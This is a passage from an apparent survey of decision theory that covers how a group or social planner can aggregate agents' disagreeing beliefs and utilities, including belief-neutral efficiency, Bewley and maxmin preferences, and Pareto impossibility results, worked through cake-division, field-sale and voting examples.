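Their "belief-neutral" criterion has the planner consider every reasonable belief, which normally means every weighted average of the agents' beliefs, and apply each one to all the agents at once. In the first version of the criterion, the planner has fixed weights for the agents' utilities, and one arrangement is superior to another if its expected weighted total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. With equal weights, not betting is superior to the pillow bet, and an even split of the cake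 is superior to the bet on its colour.

The second version does not need fixed weights. An arrangement is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from belief to belief. For example, under Stiglitz's belief, both men would do better if they left the pillow alone and Wilson gave Stiglitz $80.

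We can test the cake bet in the same way. Take a probability $q$ of red that is at least one half. By that probability, the bet is exactly as good as a lottery that gives the whole cake to Alice with chance $q$ and to Bob with chance $1-q$. Now take a chance of $1-q$ away from each of these results and use it for an even split. Alice gets the whole cake with chance $2q-1$, and the two share it with chance $2(1-q)$. The new lottery is worth

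$$30(2q-1) + 40(1-q) = 30q + 10(1-q)$$

to Alice and

$$40(1-q) = 30(1-q) + 10(1-q)$$

to Bob. Both gain $10(1-q)$ compared with the bet. If $q$ is below one half, the same argument works with Bob as the favourite, and both gain $10q$.

| Probability of red | Bet's worth to Alice and Bob | Better lottery | Its worth to Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 and 3 | All to Alice with chance 0.8, otherwise half each | 28 and 4 |
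| 0.7 | 21 and 9 | All to Alice with chance 0.4, otherwise half each | 24 and 12 |
| 0.5 | 15 and 15 | Half each for certain | 20 and 20 |
| 0.1 | 3 and 27 | All to Bob with chance 0.8, otherwise half each | 4 and 28 |

So for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some lottery over the fixed divisions is better for both owners, which makes the bet belief-neutral inefficient. The argument fails only at 0 and 1, where the bet is certain to give one owner the whole cake.

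No single lottery is better in every row, so the planner cannot use the second version to choose an alternative. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest choosing an arrangement that is efficient under every reasonable belief. The even split qualifies, because no way of dividing the cake gives a total above 40. But giving everything to Alice qualifies too, so the planner still needs a view about fairness.

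Sometimes the criterion gives no verdict. Suppose Wilson thinks the pillow is 90% likely to be poisonous, Stiglitz thinks it is 10% likely, and removing a poisonous pillow brings a benefit of $100 instead of a cost of $50. The bet then has a total expected loss of $35 under Stiglitz's belief and a total expected gain of $85 under Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. The criterion can also miss mistakes that everybody makes, because the true probability may lie outside the range of the agents' beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* builds on their work but addresses which belief a planner should select, a question the belief-neutral criterion leaves open.

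### Markets and voting rules

Brunnermeier and colleagues designed the criterion for financial markets, where the harm from a bet is usually less visible than a destroyed pillow. In their first example, two risk-averse traders with safe incomes bet because they disagree. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $50 and again have logarithmic utility, so they bet until the winner will have $90 and the loser $10. Their total utility is then ln 90 + ln 10, or about 6.8, whatever the colour. Without the bet, it would be about 7.8. The trade only moves money between them, but the added risk lowers their total expected utility under any belief.

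Trade can also reduce risk. Traders whose incomes move in opposite directions can insure each other, but disagreement may lead them to trade beyond the point of full insurance. The criterion can identify the loss from this excess trade. Speculation can also be useful, because traders who are eager to bet do more research. Rational traders do too little, since market prices let them learn some of what informed traders know without doing the research themselves. Price bubbles can cause overinvestment, but they can also revive a market that has broken down because buyers suspect that the goods on offer are bad.

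The criterion can justify a safety rule even where nobody harms anybody else. Suppose a hundred motorists agree that five of them will have an accident, but each gives himself only a 1% chance of being one of the five. Wearing a seat belt lowers a motorist's utility by 1 unit but prevents a loss of 50 units if he has an accident. Each motorist expects the belt to prevent a loss of only 0.5 units, so he leaves it off. But every motorist also believes that if everyone wore a belt, the group would lose 100 units and avoid a loss of 250. A seat-belt law is therefore superior under every motorist's beliefs, because they disagree only about who will crash.

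In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) apply a similar test to voting rules. A group must choose a rule before its members know which proposals will come up. Each voter judges the rule by its "responsiveness", the probability that the decision will match that voter's wish. If nobody's responsiveness is above one half, the opposite rule, which reverses every decision, is at least as good for everyone. Nakada and colleagues call a rule robust for a set of probabilities if, under each of them, at least one voter's responsiveness is above one half. When the set contains all the averages of the voters' beliefs, a robust rule is one that is belief-neutral efficient when its opposite is the only alternative.

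With nine voters, a two-thirds rule passes a proposal only if at least six vote for it. Suppose one probability in the set has five voters in favour of every proposal and four against, with each voter equally likely to be among the five. The rule then rejects everything, and each voter's responsiveness, the probability of getting the desired result, is 4/9. The opposite rule would raise this to 5/9, so the two-thirds rule is not robust. Simple majority rule always satisfies at least five of the nine voters, so at least one voter's responsiveness must be above one half. Nakada and colleagues prove that if the set contains every probability, the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce a tie.

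The result depends on judging all voters by the same probability. If each voter could have a different one, only a dictatorship would be sure to pass. Under any other rule, each voter loses for some pattern of votes. If each were certain that their own losing pattern would always occur, all of them would expect to lose every time.

### Mixing the planner's view with the agents'

A planner who disregards the agents' beliefs can make choices that seem harsh. Ceron and Vergopoulos describe a father with two children. He can pay for a three-year degree for each of them, or for eight years of study, up to a doctorate, for whichever child does better in the next school test. The children value only their own years at university, and each thinks it has a one-third chance of winning. The contest is therefore worth 8/3 expected years to each child, so both prefer the three-year degrees. But the contest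 yields eight years in total and the two degrees only six, so an ex post planner who weights the children equally chooses the contest, whatever probabilities the planner assigns to its outcome.

Ruth and Sam's group could keep the field under Ceron and Vergopoulos's own rule, which gives a weight of $\gamma$ to the agents' own expected utilities and $1-\gamma$ to the planner's. Ceron and Vergopoulos suggest reading this proportion as a measure of paternalism. The next table compares three choices, with equal weights on the agents and all values averaged over the two people involved. In the duel, each gentleman is now 85% sure that he will win.

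| Risky act | Value by the agents' beliefs | Value by the planner's belief | Value of the safe act | Mixed rule chooses the risky act if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel | 0.1 | −2 | 0 | $\gamma$ is above 20/21 |
| Contest for the doctorate | 8/3 | 4 | 3 | $\gamma$ is below 3/4 |
| Bet on the cake | 27 | 15 | 20 | $\gamma$ is above 5/12 |

As Ceron and Vergopoulos point out, a planner with any $\gamma$ between 3/4 and 20/21 forbids the duel and pays for both degrees. Such a planner would also accept the bet on the cake. This matches the common intuition that people may gamble with a cake but not with their lives, though the rule treats the two gambles differently only because a losing duellist loses so much more.

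The mixture has two problems of its own. Unless the agents who count share their probabilities, it violates state-independence whenever $\gamma$ is above zero, so the group no longer satisfies all of Savage's axioms. And a planner who chose $\gamma$ by looking at the duel and the two degrees would be fitting the rule to judgments already reached on other grounds.

### How much paternalism

Ceron and Vergopoulos also object more generally to planners who ignore the agents' beliefs. Such planners demand Bayesian reasoning of themselves, yet they disregard the conclusions that equally rational agents have reached by it. If reasoning well about one's own life has value, the planner should give some weight to its results.

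Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic, but argue that it is only paternalistic in a limited way. It applies only when people disagree with each other and their trades produce a loss under all their beliefs. A planner cannot use it to object to one investor putting most of her savings into a single company, because that would require judging whether she is right. The planner must also know that some of the beliefs are distorted. Their example is people who invest heavily in their employer or in firms close to their profession, and who tend to lose money by it. These people cannot be doing it for insurance, which would require the opposite investment, or because they have superior information, which would bring them gains on average. Distorted beliefs are the most likely remaining explanation.

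This defence works for a regulator who has such evidence, but it does not cover everyone who bets. Brunnermeier and colleagues explicitly set aside disagreements that come from different priors and concentrate on people who have processed their information badly. Nobody has shown that Alice or Bob did that. If they started from different priors, the calculation about the lotteries is still correct, but the planner lacks this reason to disregard their beliefs.

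### When outcomes are themselves gambles

The philosopher John Broome attacks the distinction between outcomes and uncertain prospects on which the ex post approach rests, as do Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse in a joint paper. As Mongin and Pivato report the argument, what we call an outcome is itself an uncertain prospect. For example, half a cake may be stale, and an orchard may fail. Where the planner stops describing the consequences is a matter of convention. The planner accepts the agents' own valuations of whatever counts as an outcome, including any beliefs those valuations contain, but rejects their beliefs about everything else.

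Changing how outcomes are described can therefore reverse the planner's choice, as in the cake example. If the planner treats "the robot decides by colour" as a single outcome, each owner values it at 27 and the even split at 20, so the planner chooses the bet. If the planner instead describes outcomes by how much cake each owner gets, the owners' values total 30 for the bet and 40 for the split, so the planner chooses the split.

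In a variant of the example, the cake has a cream filling at one end, so if the robot cuts it in half, only one owner gets the cream. Half a cake is worth 22 with the cream and 2 without it, and the whole cake is still worth 30. Each owner is 90% sure that the cream is in his or her own half. An even split is therefore still worth 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2 = 20 to each of them, but the planner knows that one of the halves has no cream.

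| How the planner describes outcomes | Total for the bet | Total for the even split | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the policy that the robot follows | 54 | 40 | Bet |
| By who gets how much cake | 30 | 40 | Even split |
| By who gets how much cake and the cream | 30 | 24 | Bet |

Alice and Bob's preferences and the planner's weights are the same in all three rows, and the totals would be the same whatever probabilities the planner held, so none of these can explain the reversals. The belief-neutral criterion with equal weights does not avoid the reversals, because it gives the same verdicts as the last two rows. A planner who added the owners' own expected utilities would get 54 and 40 in every row.

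Mongin finds this objection powerful. Mongin and Pivato think it favours the ex ante approach if the only alternative is the ex post approach, but may favour a compromise if one is available. The planner can also reply that a finer description changes the totals only if it reveals a further disagreement. If Alice, Bob and the planner had all thought the cream equally likely to be in either half, half a cake would have been worth 12 to each owner, and mentioning the cream would have left the total for the split at 24. So the planner needs only enough detail to reveal every relevant fact on which people's probabilities differ. That is a principled place to stop, but finding it takes a thorough inquiry into what the agents believe, since a planner who never asked about the cream would split the cake.

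## Sets of probabilities: groups that leave some comparisons undecided

So far every agent has had an exact probability for every event, but Ruth may not have one for the canal. Suppose she can only say that its probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping the field is then worth between 0.4 and 0.8 to her, and selling it is worth 0.6, so she cannot say which is better. If a lower offer made selling worth only 0.3, she would keep the field, because keeping it would be better at every probability in her range.

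Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, developed a theory of such agents. The agent has one utility function $u$ and a set $P$ of probabilities, and ranks an act $f$ at least as high as an act $g$ if

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad\text{for every } p \text{ in } P.$$

If $f$ is better under some probabilities in the set and worse under others, the agent leaves the two acts unranked. Economists call such a ranking a Bewley preference, and it has all the properties of subjective expected utility except completeness. Leaving two acts unranked is different from being indifferent between them. If Ruth were indifferent between keeping and selling, any small increase in the offer would make her sell. Because she leaves them unranked, she remains undecided even if the buyer raises the value of a sale to 0.61.

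Bewley wanted to explain why people often disagree but seldom bet. If two colleagues with the same aims and information recommend different decisions, standard theory usually implies that they have different probabilities and should be willing to bet with each other. Agents with sets of probabilities are less willing to bet. If Alice thinks red has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, the bet on the cake is worth between 15 and 27 to her, so she does not clearly prefer it to half a cake, which is worth 20. Two such agents will bet on an event only if one agent's lowest probability for it is above the other's highest.

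### Probabilities that everyone considers plausible

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, applied the ex ante Pareto principle to agents and groups with Bewley preferences. If every agent ranks one act at least as high as another, so must the group. They assumed that the agents' utilities are affinely independent, and proved that the principle holds exactly when

$$u_0 = \sum_i a_iu_i + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_0 \subseteq \bigcap_{i:\,a_i>0} P_i,$$

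where no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The group's utility is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the group may use only probabilities that every agent with a positive weight considers plausible.

Suppose Sam's set for the canal is [0.2, 0.5] and Ruth's is [0.4, 0.8]. If both owners count, the group's set must lie inside [0.4, 0.5]. It could be the whole interval or a single probability such as 0.45. Such a group respects unanimity. If Ruth gains from an act under every probability in her set and Sam gains under every probability in his, both gain under every probability from 0.4 to 0.5, so any weighted sum of their utilities rises too.

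An example with two prizes that matter only to Ruth shows why the group can't use any other probability. The prizes are a sale and a coin toss between orchard and pasture. Ruth prefers the sale, and Sam is indifferent. One contract gives the sale if the canal comes and the toss if it does not. Another gives the sale with a known chance of 0.35 and the toss otherwise. Ruth prefers the canal contract because she thinks the canal has a probability of at least 0.4, and Sam is indifferent between the contracts. But if the group considered 0.3 plausible, the canal contract would be worse at that probability, so the group could not follow Ruth's preference.

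Danan and colleagues give the example of a European climate policy. The French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under the policy between 10% and 50%, and the British government puts it between 40% and 60%. A European Commission that respects unanimity and takes both governments' views into account must use a figure between 40% and 50%. This makes sense if the governments have different but consistent evidence, because each can then rule out probabilities that the other cannot. Linear pooling would discard those exclusions. But the Commission's range is narrower than either government's, which would be hard to justify if the ranges were only guesses.

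Overlapping sets also prevent the agreements that caused trouble earlier. Whenever Ruth and Sam both prefer an act, some probability they both consider plausible supports it, so the agreement passes the no-betting test.

If Ruth narrows her set to [0.6, 0.8], it no longer overlaps with Sam's. Keeping the field is now at least as good as selling it for each owner, under every probability that owner considers plausible, so the unanimity condition applies again. But with equal weights, the group still prefers to sell, whatever the probability of the canal. Other weights may help with this decision but not with every decision, and by the theorem, the group must ignore one of the owners. The change is abrupt. With sets of [0.2, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8], the group can count both owners if it uses exactly 0.5, but if Ruth's lower limit rises to 0.51, one of them must have no weight.

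Under this rule, an agent with one exact probability can have a lot of influence, even with little weight. If Sam settles on 0.45 and has any weight at all, the group must also use 0.45, however wide Ruth's range is. If her range did not include 0.45, the group would have to ignore one of them.

Danan and colleagues also prove that if every agent has a single probability and the utilities are affinely independent, a group that respects unanimity must have a single probability too, so letting the group be undecided does not avoid Mongin's impossibility. The proof relies on the group having one utility function. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) covers a more general kind of incomplete preference, represented by a set of expected utilities. A group could use just two of these, Ruth's probability with Ruth's utilities and Sam's probability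 with Sam's. It would then have every preference they share and no others. Since Ruth and Sam disagree about every pair of orchard, pasture and sale, the group could not rank any two of those outcomes.

### Agreement about tastes

A planner who wants to include agents with incompatible beliefs can apply the Pareto principle more narrowly. Danan and colleagues propose applying it to a pair of acts only if all agents have the same utilities, up to scale and zero point, for every outcome that either act could yield. The group's utility must still be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, but its probabilities need only be weighted averages of probabilities that the agents consider plausible.

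For Ruth's [0.6, 0.8] and Sam's [0.2, 0.5], the group's set can be any part of [0.2, 0.8], including the gap between their sets, but it can't go beyond that interval. Suppose the possible outcomes are a sale and a flood, and both owners consider the flood worse. Both would rather face a flood only if the canal comes than face a known 0.85 chance of a flood, since neither thinks the canal's probability could be above 0.8. If the group considered 0.9 plausible, it would have the opposite preference at that probability.

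This theorem connects two proposals for agents who each have one probability. If Ruth's probability is 0.8 and Sam's is 0.3, the group may use any set inside [0.3, 0.8]. A single point gives a linear pool, and the whole interval gives the belief-neutral criterion, which *Robust Social Planning* describes as a special case of this framework. Pivato and Tchouante's separate axiom for beliefs puts the same limits on the group's set.

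### When some probabilities are more plausible than others

A Bewley preference gives every probability in the set full force and ignores every probability outside it. Ruth might instead think that 0.5 is the most plausible figure for the canal and take other figures less seriously the further they are from 0.5. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, examines whether such gradual opinions are easier to combine. His agents have "variational Bewley preferences", which rank $f$ at least as high as $g$ if

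$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) + c(p) \ge \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s)) \quad\text{for every } p.$$

The number $c(p)$ is the most by which $f$ may do worse than $g$ under the probability $p$ and still rank at least as high. It is zero for the probabilities that the agent finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. In an ordinary Bewley preference, $c(p)$ is zero for probabilities inside the set and infinite for those outside it.

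Nakamura assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily good or bad and that the agents' utilities are affinely independent. He proves that if the group respects unanimity, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs and its allowance satisfies

$$c_0(p) \ge a_i\,c_i(p)$$

for every agent $i$ and every probability $p$. The group's allowance must be zero somewhere, because some probability has to be most plausible. At that probability, the allowance of every agent with a positive weight must be zero as well. The group can therefore count everybody only if there is a probability that everybody finds most plausible.

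Suppose Ruth's allowance for a probability $q$ of the canal is $(q-0.50)^2$ and Sam's is $(q-0.51)^2$. They take the same probabilities seriously, and to nearly the same degree. But no $q$ makes both allowances zero, so the group must ignore either Ruth or Sam. Dick and Jane faced the same result when their probabilities were 0.50 and 0.51.

As in their case, a group that accepted small violations would lose very little. At a probability of 0.505, each owner's allowance is 0.000025. If the group used only that probability and weights that sum to 1, it could expect to gain at most 0.000025 by overriding a shared preference.

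Another drawback of gradual opinions is that the resulting preferences may be intransitive. At a probability of 0.7, Ruth's allowance is 0.04. Judged at that probability alone, she would accept an exchange that loses her 0.03, and then another like it, but not a single exchange that loses her 0.06. Nakamura notes that the only transitive preferences of this kind are ordinary Bewley preferences. So even a group that gives up both completeness and transitivity cannot, in general, count everyone.

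He leaves open whether a weaker Pareto principle would help. Counting only agreements between agents with the same tastes does not work well here, because allowances are measured in units of utility. If we double the numbers in Ruth's utility function, we must also double her allowances to describe the same preferences, so we can't combine opinions about plausibility separately from tastes.

Nakamura also points out a parallel with research on betting. When total wealth is the same in every state, agents with the complete version of these preferences can reach a Pareto-optimal division without betting if and only if they share a most plausible probability. For agents with plain sets of probabilities, it is enough that the sets overlap. In each case, the same condition allows a group to give weight to every member's preferences.

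### Agreement that an act is not better

The Pareto principle applies only when every agent ranks the same act at least as high as the other. If Ruth prefers act $g$ to act $f$ and Sam can't compare them, the principle doesn't apply, even though neither agent ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proposes to respect this kind of agreement too. Under its "Pareto\*" principle, if no agent ranks $f$ at least as high as $g$, the group must not do so either.

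Ordinary unanimity forces the group to use a small set of probabilities, but Pareto\* requires a large one. Suppose Ruth's set is again [0.4, 0.8] and the group uses [0.4, 0.5]. One contract again gives a sale if the canal comes and the coin toss otherwise, while the alternative gives the sale with a known chance of 0.55. The group ranks the alternative higher because it thinks the canal has a probability of at most 0.5. Ruth does not, because she also considers 0.8 plausible. If the first contract includes a tiny bonus for Sam, he prefers it. Neither owner then ranks the alternative at least as high as the first contract, but the group still does if the bonus is small enough. To avoid such cases, the group must consider plausible every probability that any agent with a positive weight considers plausible.

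Pareto\* leads to trouble even when everyone shares the same set of probabilities. Suppose two politicians, Ann and an opponent, are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to her opponent in one state, and these values are swapped in the other. Both think that the state that favours Ann has a probability $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8. The reform's expected value is $100q - 70$ for Ann and $30 - 100q$ for her opponent.

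At a probability of 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to Ann, and at 0.2 it is worth 10 to her opponent, so neither ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform. By Pareto\*, the group must not do so either. But the reform's total value to the two politicians is −40 at every probability, so a group that weights them equally prefers the status quo under every belief. The politicians' agreement is spurious because each relies on a different part of the set of probabilities they share.

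The theorem also covers other weights and other choices. Under Pareto\*, with affinely independent utilities, the group can give positive weight to more than one agent only if those agents all have the same single probability. Otherwise it must take its values from one agent, and if ordinary unanimity also holds, it must take its set of probabilities from that agent too. This is much more restrictive than the result for ordinary unanimity, which allows a group to give positive weight to everyone whose sets of probabilities overlap. It is a strong reason to reject Pareto\* in its full form, because the politicians' refusal to endorse the status quo gives the group no common reason to doubt the status quo.

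The paper therefore restricts Pareto\* to acts about which the agents' tastes agree. Suppose both politicians get 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so the reform is worth $100q - 70$ to each. Ann, whose set is [0.6, 0.8], is undecided, and her opponent, whose set is [0.2, 0.3], rejects the reform. Ordinary unanimity with agreed tastes would still allow the group to use 0.8 as its only probability and favour the reform, although neither politician does.

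The restricted principle rules this out. However we pick one probability from each agent's set, the group's set must contain a weighted average of the ones we picked. If we pick 0.6 for Ann and 0.3 for her opponent, the group's set must contain some probability between 0.3 and 0.6. At any such probability the reform is worth less than the status quo, so the group can't endorse the reform.

For Ruth and Sam, the three workable conditions have the following effects on the group's set:

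| Condition | Ruth [0.4, 0.8], Sam [0.2, 0.5] | Ruth [0.6, 0.8], Sam [0.2, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unanimity, with both owners counting | Inside [0.4, 0.5] | Impossible |
| Ordinary unanimity where tastes agree | Inside [0.2, 0.8] | Inside [0.2, 0.8] |
| Pareto\* where tastes agree | Contains all of [0.4, 0.5] | Contains some probability from 0.5 to 0.6 |

When the owners' sets overlap, the group can satisfy all three conditions, but only by adopting exactly [0.4, 0.5], the range that Ruth and Sam have in common. When their sets do not overlap, the group can satisfy the last two conditions with a single probability, such as 0.55. Oddly, the group can hold an exact opinion when its members' beliefs are incompatible, but not when they share the same doubts.

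People can also be unsure about their values. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026) gives each agent a set of utility functions, while everyone accepts the same probabilities. Ruth might not know whether a sale is worth 0.4 or 0.6 to her. If all the agents' utility functions agree in ranking at least one outcome above another, Pareto\* holds exactly when, for every choice of one utility function per agent, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions, up to scale and zero point. The full principle does not force the group to choose a dictator here, because agents with the same probabilities cannot reach agreement by relying on different beliefs.

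### What to do when the group has no answer

How often a group is undecided depends on the width of its set of probabilities and on the choices it faces. Suppose Ruth's utilities have a weight of 0.8 and Sam's 0.2, so that the group values an orchard at 0.8 and pasture at 0.2. If its set is [0.2, 0.8], keeping the field is worth between 0.32 and 0.68, so the group can't decide whether to accept a sale worth 0.58. If buyers' offers were spread evenly between the value of pasture and the value of an orchard, the group would be undecided about 60% of them. With a set of [0.4, 0.5], keeping the field would be worth between 0.44 and 0.50, and the group would be undecided about only 10% of offers.

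These percentages depend on the assumed spread of offers, so there is no reason to expect the same figures elsewhere. Karni and Vierø (2021) propose general measures of how incomplete a preference is, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes, and ways to elicit them from people. An undecided group still can't use these measures alone to decide what to do.

Bewley's answer is inertia, meaning that an agent keeps the status quo unless it clearly prefers an alternative. Ruth and Sam already own the field, so their group would keep it. The rule also protects the group from exploitation. Without it, the group might exchange a sale worth 0.58 for the field, and then the field for a sale worth 0.57, because it can't rank either sale against the field. It would end up with a worse deal than it started with. Under inertia, it would refuse the first exchange.

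Inertia gives much power to whoever defines the status quo. If the owners had already signed a contract to sell, with a right to withdraw, the same group would sell. Some choices also have no obvious status quo, such as how to divide a cake that nobody owns yet. Bewley concedes that rationality permits inertia but does not require it, and that a theory that often fails to predict a choice may be defective for that reason.

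The group could instead discard every option that is clearly worse than another and pick from the rest. Danan and colleagues show that it can easily find one of the remaining options by maximizing expected utility at any probability in the interior of its set. This method can miss some acceptable options when the group has only a few to choose from. For instance, suppose the group can choose one of two bets, with expected utilities $q$ and $1-q$ when an event has probability $q$, or an option worth 0.45 in every state. The third option is never the best at any $q$, because one of the bets is always worth at least 0.5. But if the group's set of values for $q$ is [0.2, 0.8], neither bet is clearly better than the third option.

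To choose among the remaining options, the group needs a complete ranking that keeps all the comparisons it has already made. Danan and colleagues prove that any such ranking, if it is transitive and satisfies a mild continuity condition, gives each act the value

$$\alpha \times \text{lowest expected utility} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{highest expected utility},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, measures caution, and may vary from act to act. In the example, keeping the field is worth $0.68 - 0.36\alpha$, so the group keeps it over a sale worth 0.58 only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.28.

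The owners' shared preferences do not determine $\alpha$. In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) make a similar point about measuring well-being, that any procedure for turning incomplete preferences into a complete ranking involves a substantive normative choice. If every member is undecided between the same two acts, a complete ranking also violates Pareto\*, even if the members' tastes agree, because it must rank one act at least as high as the other.

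## Sets of probabilities: groups that always decide

An agent with a set of probabilities need not stay undecided. Under maxmin expected utility, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, the agent values each act at its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in P} \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

If Ruth puts the canal's probability between 0.4 and 0.8, keeping the field is worth 0.4 to her at worst. Selling it is worth 0.6, so she sells. Every act gets a single number, its worst-case value, so she can rank any two of them.

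Economists call uncertainty without exact probabilities "ambiguity", and the maxmin rule makes an agent averse to it. Suppose Ruth narrows her range to [0.4, 0.6]. Keeping the field is still worth 0.4 to her, and so is the reverse contract, which gives pasture with the canal and an orchard without it. But if a coin decides between the two contracts, she has an even chance of an orchard whatever the county does, which is worth 0.5. An agent who is neutral to ambiguity, such as one with a single exact probability, never gains from such a hedge between contracts they value equally.

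This kind of caution looks like a natural response to disagreement. If Ruth's exact probability is 0.8 and Sam's is 0.3, a group that considers every probability from 0.3 to 0.8 can still choose between any two acts without deciding whether Ruth or Sam is right.

It does not escape the impossibility, because Chambers and Hayashi's argument does not rely on the sure-thing principle. With equal weights, the group values an orchard and pasture at 0.5 each, so keeping the field and the reverse contract are both worth 0.5 to it, with or without the canal. The group is therefore indifferent between them under every set of probabilities, but both owners prefer to keep the field (by 0.8 to 0.2 for Ruth and 0.7 to 0.3 for Sam).

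### Owners who share their doubts

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, prove that no compromise is possible between cautious agents who share a set of probabilities, although Harsanyi's theorem allows one between agents who share a single probability. Suppose Ruth and Sam both have the range [0.4, 0.6] and compare keeping the field with a coin toss between orchard and pasture. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each.

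| | Canal | No canal | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's utility from keeping the field | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sam's utility from keeping the field | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Group's utility, with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both owners prefer the coin toss, but the group is indifferent, which violates weak Pareto. The group is indifferent because one owner's loss is always the other's gain and the group itself faces no ambiguity.

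With unequal weights, the same problem arises for other acts. If Ruth's utilities count twice as much as Sam's, the group is indifferent between a sale and a lottery that gives an orchard with probability 0.7 and pasture otherwise. A contract that gives the lottery if there is a canal and the sale otherwise is worth 0.64 to Ruth and 0.38 to Sam. A coin toss between the lottery and the sale is worth 0.65 to Ruth and 0.40 to Sam. Both owners prefer the coin toss to the contract, but the group is again indifferent between them.

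The theorem covers many rules besides maxmin. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, that the group satisfies weak Pareto, and that each agent has a preference between some two lotteries that all the other agents are indifferent between. It also assumes that there is a class of acts, usually those with the same outcome in every state, that neither the agents nor the group can use as a hedge. The last assumption is a weak sure-thing principle: changing the part that two simple acts share can turn a strict preference between them into indifference but cannot reverse it. Under these conditions, a group can give weight to two or more agents only if all of them are neutral to ambiguity, so an agent who is not neutral either dictates or has no weight.

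The proof measures each agent's attitude to ambiguity by adding the agent's values for "$f$ if the canal comes, $g$ otherwise" and "$g$ if the canal comes, $f$ otherwise", then subtracting the values of getting $f$ for certain and $g$ for certain. For Ruth, with an orchard as $f$ and pasture as $g$, this gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 − 0 = −0.2. Gajdos and colleagues show that the result is always a constant $k$ times the gap between the agent's values for $f$ and $g$, and that $k$ is zero for an agent who is neutral to ambiguity.

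The Pareto principle makes the group's value a weighted sum of the agents' values. If only Ruth has a preference between $f$ and $g$, the group must have the same $k$ as Ruth, and by the same reasoning it must have the same $k$ as Sam. The aggregation fails when we choose lotteries that Ruth and Sam rank in opposite ways and the group considers equally good. The group's gap is zero, so its total must be zero. But the weighted sum of Ruth's and Sam's totals is $k$ times a positive number, so $k$ must be zero.

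Every agent who influences the group's preferences must have the same $k$ as the group, so an agent who likes ambiguity cannot offset one who dislikes it. State-dependent utilities do not avoid this result either, because the theorem already allows them.

Gajdos and colleagues also conclude that restricting unanimity to agents with the same beliefs would not help, since the impossibility holds even when all agents have the same set. That conclusion depends on treating agents who share a set as having the same beliefs. Ruth and Sam share a set but rely on opposite ends of it, because her worst case is a probability of 0.4 and his is 0.6. No single probability would make both of them prefer the coin toss to keeping the field, so their agreement fails the no-betting test. A planner who counted unanimity only on events with one exact, agreed probability could ignore their agreement. Owners with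 Bewley preferences would not create the conflict either, since they would leave the two options unranked.

### Adding across owners or across states

*Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) extends the impossibility to a class that includes most of the rules economists have proposed for ambiguity. The agents have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, and they follow expected utility wherever the probabilities are known. They also respect dominance, preferring an act that is at least as good in every state and better in one. If the group also has such preferences, satisfies strong Pareto, and has members with sufficiently diverse tastes, all its members must maximize subjective expected utility with the same probabilities.

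The table of utilities shows where the restriction comes from. Dominance allows us to work down the columns, combining the owners' utilities in each state and then valuing the bottom row by the group's rule. Strong Pareto allows us to work along the rows, valuing each owner's row by that owner's rule and then combining the results. The two routes must agree for every table:

$$W\big(I_1(\text{row }1),\dots,I_n(\text{row }n)\big) = I_0\big(w(\text{column }1),\dots,w(\text{column }S)\big).$$

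Here $I_i$ is agent $i$'s rule, $I_0$ is the group's, and $w$ and $W$ combine the agents' figures. The only continuous, increasing solutions are sums, possibly of rescaled utilities. By Harsanyi's theorem, $w$ is already a plain weighted sum, so the utilities cannot be rescaled. Every agent must therefore add utilities across states with the same fixed weights, which are the shared probabilities. For Ruth and Sam's table, the columns give 0.5 and the rows give 0.4, so no group rule can agree with both.

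The two theorems overlap, but neither contains the other. Zuber's theorem excludes agents who consider every probability possible, because a better outcome in a good state would not improve their worst case. Gajdos and colleagues use such agents in their example. Their theorem does not cover "smooth" preferences, under which an agent weighs the expected utilities from many probabilities instead of taking the lowest, but Zuber's does. Gajdos and colleagues constructed a counterexample for smooth preferences and conjectured a wider impossibility.

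A group can respect unanimity if it gives up some of its own rationality. It could value each act at the lowest value any member gives it. With the owners' exact beliefs, keeping the field is then worth 0.7 and selling it 0.5, so the group keeps it. But this group values an orchard and pasture at 0 each, and a coin toss between them at 0.5. Because its caution is about the worse-off owner rather than the canal, it departs from expected utility even where everyone knows the probabilities.

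The group could instead add its members' maxmin values and give up the weak sure-thing principle. When both owners have the range [0.4, 0.6], such a group assigns a value of 0.4 to keeping the field but 0.5 to each of the two possible results, orchard and pasture. Gajdos and colleagues point out that the group then fails a standard of rationality that its members meet.

### Experts who share the decision maker's values

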